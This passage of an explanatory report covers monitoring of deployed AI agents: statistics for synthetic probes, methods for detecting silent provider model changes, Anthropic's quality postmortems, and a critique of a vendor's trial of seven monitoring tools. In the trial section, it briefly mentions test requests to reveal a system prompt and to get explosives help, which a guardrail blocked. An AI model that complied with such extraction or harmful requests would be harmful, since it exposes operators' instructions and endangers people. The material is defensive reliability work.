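If the drop from 95 to 90 percent affects all of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations alike, about 75 more customers get a bad answer during that day and a half. If the shop already knows the 95 percent precisely from a long record before the change, it needs only about 185 new probes, which take 15 hours.

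The formula assumes that the probes are independent and that the shop makes a single comparison. If the shop ran a new comparison every day at the 5 percent level, it would have about a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The result also applies only to the questions in the probes, so asking for the refund limit 430 times gives a precise pass rate for that question but no information about the agent's answers on exchanges.

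Alert rules face the same trade-off. With a pass rate of 95 percent and 288 probes a day, an alert on every failure would go off about 14 times a day, and Google warns that people start to ignore alerts that come too often. Alerting only after three failures in a row cuts this to about one false alarm a month. But if the pass rate drops to 90 percent, this rule takes about four days on average to trigger an alert, so the shop would need to compare pass rates separately to notice a gradual decline.

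### Detecting a change in the model

An agent can get worse even if the company using it changes nothing. Most companies rent their model from a provider, which can change the model or the computers it runs on without notice. Three times in 2025, for instance, a modified system prompt (the model's standing instructions) reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

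Researchers have looked for ways to detect such changes from outside. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues studied how ChatGPT's behaviour drifted by giving it test questions at different times. That approach measures performance directly but requires many long answers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared the linguistic features of two text samples instead of using benchmark questions. A statistical test on simple features could distinguish five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

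Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the test to a single token of output. Some providers return the log probabilities of the model's leading candidates for each token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. The method works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the candidates. Repeat this to get, for example, ten samples.
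2. Do the same later.
3. Average the log probability of each candidate in each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the samples between the two periods many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

The last step is necessary because the log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same.

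Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared it with two alternatives. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
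| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals of the first and last methods overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage is its lower cost. It was also more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected when one in 1,024 of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, had been removed, while comparing replies worked only when half had been removed.

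They then tested 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses where providers offer models, every hour for more than four months. At the provider Fireworks, the method flagged nine likely changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or about two per endpoint per year. At Chutes, it flagged 11 in a combined 13 years. These changes are inferred statistically, and the method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Its main practical limit is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them.

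A follow-up removes that requirement. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model gives each candidate token a score, and at temperature *T* the chance of picking the first of two candidates with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)).

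If the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time. Suppose an update raises the first score by 0.05. At temperature 1, the first token's share goes from 50 to 51 percent, a change that would take thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.01, it goes from 50 to 99 percent, and a few requests are enough. For an ordinary prompt, where the first token leads by 2 points, the answer at low temperature is almost always the same before and after the update.

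The researchers find border inputs by trial and error, sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three tries catch an exact two-way tie 75 percent of the time. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough on most of the commercial services they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and report that it is comparable in accuracy to log-probability methods and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only output text.

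All of these methods except the benchmark questions detect any change in the model, including an improvement, so they can't show whether its answers are wrong. The shop would also have to send these requests directly to the provider, because its own agent adds instructions and documents to every message. The requests would not have revealed the wrong refund, because the old page caused it and the model had not changed.

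### Two declines that evaluations missed

The best-documented cases of a provider's model getting worse come from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent.
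- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or caused obvious syntax errors in code.
- **Token selection.** Code deployed around the same time triggered a hidden compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups first. These checks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation. The company investigated only in late August, when the complaints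 had become more frequent and persistent. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

A customer's own probes would probably have been slow to detect the routing fault. Suppose that misrouted requests passed a probe 75 percent of the time and correctly routed ones passed 95 percent of the time. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would take about 300,000 probes in each period, or nearly three years at one probe every five minutes. With 16 percent misrouted, the pass rate would fall by 3.2 points, and detection would take about 940 probes in each period, or a little over three days. Even this is optimistic, because 16 percent was the rate in the peak hour.

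The fault also affected users unevenly. Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so a few customers could have a bad experience while the average hardly changed. By contrast, a simple assertion such as "An English question should not get Thai characters in the reply" can check for the corrupted characters. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

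The second case affected an agent but not the model it runs on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The last column is inferred from Anthropic's description.

| Change | Dates | Reported effect | What a probe would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Difficult tasks at the default setting |
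| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | A session that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to keep text short | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality | Enough coding tasks to notice a small drop |

The interface that other companies use to reach the model was unaffected, so neither a probe of the model alone nor the methods for detecting model changes would have found anything. Only a probe of the complete agent could have detected the faults, but one that opened a new conversation every five minutes would never have triggered the second fault.

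The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop. If that was a fall in pass rate from 95 to 92 percent, a probe every five minutes would have taken nearly four days to detect it, about as long as the instruction was in place.

Anthropic's evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that one reason was that Anthropic's staff used different builds of Claude Code from the public. Users found the decline, and Anthropic credits those who sent reports or posted reproducible examples. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. The symptoms she found closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.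 Her method was closer to trace analysis than to probing, and it benefited from long sessions of real work, which a short probe doesn't imitate.

### Does it matter where the probe comes from?

Most monitoring services send test requests from datacentres. AgentStatus' *Your Synthetic Monitor Can't Reach 64% of AI Agents* (2026) argues that many agents block these requests. It compares 1.55 million tests from datacentre addresses with 4.85 million from home internet connections, all on the same 6,228 agents.

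| Result | From datacentres | From home connections |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with an error code in the 400s | 74.2% | 22.6% |
| Of all tests, refused for sending too many requests (code 429) | 67.3% | 15.8% |
| Remaining refusals (by subtraction) | 6.9% | 6.8% |

AgentStatus reports that 64 percent of the agents rejected more than half of the tests sent from datacentres while accepting those from home connections at normal rates, and that none did the reverse.

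The idea is plausible, since many websites use services that filter out automated traffic and treat datacentre addresses with suspicion. But AgentStatus sells probes from home connections, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the data. In the last row of the table, rate limits account for nearly the whole gap, and servers often apply these limits to each address separately. If the datacentre tests came from fewer addresses or in faster bursts, the testing itself may have caused many of the refusals. AgentStatus doesn't report how many addresses it used or how often each one sent requests.

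The two groups were not comparable in other ways either. The company assembled them afterwards from old test jobs, and the datacentre group consisted of suppliers it had removed from its network, which it calls "terminated gaming-farm providers". Their addresses may have had a worse reputation than those of an ordinary monitoring service. The 74 percent is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an established vendor sent a shop one probe every five minutes.

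AgentStatus has also narrowed its claim about probe location. In May 2026 it reported that, among agents that answered datacentre probes, 42 percent gave meaningfully more correct answers to home connections. In its later analysis of the same agents, when requests got through, 59 percent of answers to datacentre probes were correct, compared with 57 percent for home probes. The company now says that a probe's location affects whether it reaches the agent, and that earlier comparisons had counted blocked requests as wrong answers.

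A team that probes its own agent can solve this problem easily. AgentStatus notes that the operator can allowlist the probe's addresses or give the probe a way to log in. The shop should do this and record a 429 as a failure to run the test, separate from a wrong answer. The probe then no longer tests the filter that customers pass through, so a few additional probes from ordinary connections would still help the shop notice when the filter blocks customers.

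The right answer can depend on a probe's location, because some agents infer a country from the caller's IP address and use it to choose a telephone number, opening hours or local rules. If the shop's refund limit differed between countries, the shop would need a probe in each country, with that country's limit as the known answer.

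## One test agent and seven tools: what a side-by-side trial found

Carmel Labs, which sells outside probes through AgentStatus, published a trial of seven monitoring products in May 2026. It concluded that the market lacks a tool that continuously tests agents from outside and judges whether their answers are right. Despite the company's commercial interest in that conclusion, the results are useful because the trial tested all four kinds of tool on the same faulty agent.

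### The test agent

The agent was a small web service built on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had no tools, documents or memory. Each request contained a message, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a field that selected one of six behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Normal | Answered "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Slow | Gave the right answer after a pause of eight seconds |
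| False answer | Put the capital of France in Berlin and the Eiffel Tower in Madrid |
| Refusal | Answered "I can't help with that." |
| Error | Returned status 500 |
| Wrong language | Answered an English question in Spanish |

The false answer matters most because it is a silent failure. AgentStatus says these behaviours account for the overwhelming majority of failures in live agents, but it gives no data. None of them involves an action, so the trial did not test anything like a wrong refund.

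### Results for the false answer

| Product | Kind of tool | Result | What supplied the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkly | Synthetic probe | Not reported | A status code, later a text match |
| Datadog, expecting "Paris" | Synthetic probe | Failed at all 28 locations | The right word, written by a person |
| Datadog, expecting "Berlin" | Synthetic probe | Passed at all 28 locations | The wrong word, written by a person |
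| Logfire | Tracing | Recorded as a success | Nothing |
| Langfuse | Tracing with an added judge | Marked wrong | GPT-4 |
| LangSmith | Tracing | Text missing at first, then stored without a verdict | Nothing |
| promptfoo | Test suite | Failed | A forbidden word and an LLM judge |
| Lakera | Guardrail | Passed | Detectors for attacks, harmful content and personal data |

Checkly, a monitoring service for developers, started with settings for an ordinary web page. It sent a request from six Amazon datacentres and required status 200 in response. The request contained no message, so AgentStatus had to change it before the agent received a question.

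AgentStatus changed one word in the Datadog test, and 28 failures became 28 passes, although the agent's reply was the same. Datadog's AI feature for explaining failures described the false answer as a possible "API or data regression". Datadog keeps the text of a reply only when a test fails, so a team that had mistakenly entered "Berlin" couldn't read what the agent had been telling people.

Logfire, a tracing product from Pydantic, stored the false answer in full. It labelled the span "Info", the level for routine events, and recorded status 200 and no exception.

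AgentStatus set up a judge in Langfuse with the question "Is the assistant's response factually correct?" The judge returned NO for the false reply some minutes after the agent sent it. AgentStatus spot-checked the judge and put its accuracy at 80 to 90 percent, but didn't say how many replies it checked or how many were false. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the judge flags a false reply.

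For promptfoo, AgentStatus wrote one test case per behaviour. The normal reply passed and the other five failed, each for the right reason. The slow reply, for example, took 9.6 seconds against a limit of 5 seconds. This is the best result in the trial, but AgentStatus knew the faults when it wrote the tests. One assertion for the false answer prohibited the word "Berlin". The judge's criterion, that the agent should answer the geography question correctly, is a fairer test because it would also catch other wrong answers, such as "Madrid".

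Lakera's default detectors flagged none of the six behaviours. They did block both attacks that AgentStatus added as a check: a request to reveal the system prompt and a request for help with explosives. AgentStatus says the product should behave this way, since a mistake about geography isn't a security threat.

### Did LangSmith ignore the standard names?

LangSmith's dashboard listed the agent's traces, but the input and output columns were empty. AgentStatus queried the stored data and found 188 records, all with no text and token counts of zero. When it changed the agent to send OpenInference attributes as well as the `gen_ai` ones, the text appeared, including the false answer. AgentStatus concluded that LangSmith doesn't read prompts, replies or token counts from `gen_ai` attributes.

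LangSmith's documentation contradicts this. *Trace with OpenTelemetry*, by LangSmith's maker, LangChain, lists attributes from both conventions that LangSmith converts to its own fields. A version from November 2025, six months before the trial, already listed names such as `gen_ai.completion.0.content` for the model's reply.

More probably, the test agent used attribute names that LangSmith didn't recognise. AgentStatus reports that the reply was stored in `gen_ai.response.text`, which is in neither version of LangChain's list, and that token counts were stored in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. The older list has only `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` for these counts, while the current list has both names. This would explain the missing text and the zeros, but confirming it would require the agent's code.

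AgentStatus is right that a team can follow one naming convention and find its data missing in another product. Some vendors now handle this themselves. MLflow's *Attribute Mapping Reference* describes translators that convert several conventions as spans arrive, and Datadog's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation* offers a choice between `gen_ai` and OpenInference names.

Spans can also go missing for reasons unrelated to names. LangSmith returns status 200 when it receives a batch of spans, before processing them. LangChain warns that LangSmith eventually discards a span without an error message if its parent never arrives, perhaps because another service sent the parent to a different product.

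AgentStatus reports a similar loss in Langfuse, where spans that lacked a particular header were silently dropped. But Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* says such spans can arrive up to ten minutes late. Langfuse said the same in early June 2026, soon after the trial, so AgentStatus may have checked before the spans arrived.

### The kind of tool or the source of the verdict?

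AgentStatus says that only promptfoo, the evaluation framework, correctly identified the false answer, and that every other tool either passed it or failed it for the wrong reason. It explains these results by the kind of tool, classifying the products by where their tests come from and whether they examine the form or the meaning of a reply. In this classification, no product continuously tests meaning from users' locations.

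The trial's results don't support this. Langfuse's judge also marked the answer wrong, and for the right reason. Datadog's test failed the answer when the test's expected word was correct. So tools of three of the four kinds caught the false answer once someone had supplied a known answer or a judge. Logfire, LangSmith and Lakera had neither a known answer nor a judge.

Two comparisons within the same kind of tool strengthen the case. Logfire and Langfuse are both tracing tools and both stored the false answer, but only Langfuse had a judge. In the Datadog comparison, the product was also the same, and the result depended on one word.

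A wrong reference would cause errors in promptfoo as well as in synthetic monitoring, although AgentStatus treats the switch to "Berlin" as a weakness of the latter. If the judge's criterion had named Berlin as the right answer, a judge that followed it would have passed the false reply, but AgentStatus didn't test this.

The difference between Datadog and promptfoo may also be smaller than it looks. Datadog can check whether a reply contains the word "Paris" and arrives within five seconds. A test with those two assertions should catch all five faults and pass the normal reply, as promptfoo did. The false answer, the refusal and the error message don't contain "Paris", the Spanish reply has "París" instead, and the slow reply would exceed the time limit. This works because the right answer is a single word, and it catches the Spanish reply only because the two languages happen to spell that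 word differently.

### Is the empty corner really empty?

AgentStatus ran promptfoo against the agent's public web address, so those tests already checked the meaning of its replies from outside. A team could run the same file every five minutes from a home internet connection and get most of what AgentStatus says is missing. It would need a scheduler and a few judge calls. Another vendor, the monitoring company Catchpoint, advertises something similar. According to an announcement on the trade news site APMdigest, it offers synthetic prompts that check the accuracy and consistency of replies.

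AgentStatus's specification also requires test inputs drawn from real traffic, which is hard for any probe to provide because it sends requests that somebody prepared. To base those requests on what customers ask, the vendor needs access to stored conversations, which come from inside the system.

AgentStatus's own product also has to be given a verdict on whether an answer is correct. In July 2026, AgentStatus said it uses questions with known answers where it has them and two LLM judges for open-ended replies. Its other checks look for contradictions, so they would pass an agent that always answers "Berlin". AgentStatus concedes that these checks miss errors an agent makes consistently.

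One of the trial's arguments for probing from home connections rests on a mistake. Batching can slightly change a hosted model's output, but a probe's origin shouldn't affect the batch, because the agent's server calls the model wherever the probe came from. AgentStatus argues that probes from datacentres share batches with other datacentre traffic, while probes from homes share them with real users. In July, AgentStatus itself says that requests from an agent's tools leave from the agent's own infrastructure, and much the same reasoning applies to calls to the model.

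The argument about cost is better, though it depends on the agent. AgentStatus paid about $0.0003 per judged assertion and estimates that judging an agent with a million daily requests would cost $300 to $3,000 a day, which it considers too expensive for most teams. The shop's refund conversations would each cost more to judge because they are longer. At the prices assumed earlier, a judge that reads 2,500 tokens and writes 100 costs about $0.009 per conversation, nearly half as much as the agent itself. Judging 1,000 conversations a day would cost $9, far less than a single wrong refund of $80.

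### Weaknesses of the trial

The false answer was fixed in advance, so every run produced the same text. Datadog's 28 locations therefore repeated one observation 28 times. The results show only that Datadog applies a text match consistently.

The question was also unusually easy to judge. GPT-4's training data included the capital of France, so the judge in Langfuse needed no reference. The same judge couldn't check a particular shop's refund limit unless the shop supplied it. The trial shows that a judge can catch errors in common knowledge, but businesses mostly need answers about their own prices, rules and customers.

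The trial included only one sound behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms. It also supports only limited conclusions about each kind of tool, because promptfoo was the only test framework and Lakera, run with its default policy, was the only guardrail. AgentStatus tested none of the guardrails that can compare a reply with a source text or with formal rules. It offers the agent's code and the detailed results only on request.

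The write-up also contains several slips:

- It says that Checkly's default check required status 200 and that it passed when the agent returned 405, the code for a request method that the server doesn't accept. Both can't be true. A check that required 200 would have failed and alerted the team to its wrong settings.
- It says that a search for "Paris" would reject "Paris, France", which contains the word.
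- It criticises the same search for rejecting a Spanish answer, although its promptfoo tests count a Spanish answer as a fault.
- It describes about 188 Datadog results as the product of "a few hours". With 28 locations and a test every five minutes, they take about half an hour.
- It attributes the `gen_ai` names to W3C, the web standards body. They belong to OpenTelemetry.

These errors don't change what happened to the false answer, but they suggest that nobody checked the write-up closely.

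### Feature tables in the research surveys

Academic surveys cover more products than AgentStatus did, but they compare the products by what data they collect. *Agent System Operations*, a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, has a table showing which of 17 tools offer system, cost, retrieval and performance metrics, logs, and traces. All 17 offer logs and traces. Eleven of the rows are identical, including those for Helicone, which combines monitoring with the reuse of stored replies, and DeepEval, which mainly scores outputs. The table has no column for whether a tool detects wrong answers.

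*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, has nearly the same table. It gives success rate and tool-call accuracy as examples of performance metrics. Someone has to define success before a tool can chart it, and a tick in the table doesn't show who defined it.

The surveys are more informative about how products have come to span more than one kind. According to the 2026 edition, monitoring tools now also offer test datasets, experiments, evaluations and help with improving prompts. LangSmith combines tracing with evaluation and dataset management. Langfuse can run judges on traces and group the traces into experiments. Datadog sells both the probes used in the trial and a tracing product for agents. AgentStatus advertises checks on whether an agent used the right tools, which overlaps with test suites.

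A product's category is therefore a poor guide to what a team has running. Without a judge, Langfuse would have stored the false answer just as Logfire did.

### Evidence from groups that don't sell monitoring

Independent trials of these products are hard to find. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures agents rather than the tools that monitor them. It scores 15 agents on two benchmarks for qualities such as consistency and robustness, and finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

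A small experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer, although it tests their own proposed stages of monitoring and repair. They wrote 32 tasks, including refunds, and ran each three times. In the faulty runs, they changed one decision, such as by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. A detector built on DeepSeek V4 Flash monitored the agent's messages, tool results and snapshots of the system's state. It flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 sound ones.

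Unlike AgentStatus, Wang and colleagues report both kinds of error. Each task appeared three times, so their 24 sound runs were not independent. Even if they had been, a detector with no false alarms could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 12 percent. The researchers also inserted the faults themselves, and a skipped check leaves a visible gap in the record, unlike the shop's wrong refund.

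The results on timing are relevant to any agent that takes actions. When the system intervened only after a failed run, 99 percent of runs ended in the correct state, but only 50 percent avoided an unsafe operation. The agent could correct an order afterward, but by then it had already changed the wrong one. When the system detected faults during the run, 87.5 percent of runs avoided an unsafe operation.

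Neither experiment varies the kind of tool and the source of the verdict separately. A trial could do so by sending the same refund conversations through a probe, a tracing tool with a judge, a test suite and a guardrail, giving each one first no policy, then the old policy page, then the current one. It would also need many refunds that the shop does owe. If a tool raised no false alarms on 300 of those, its false-positive rate would probably be below 1 percent.
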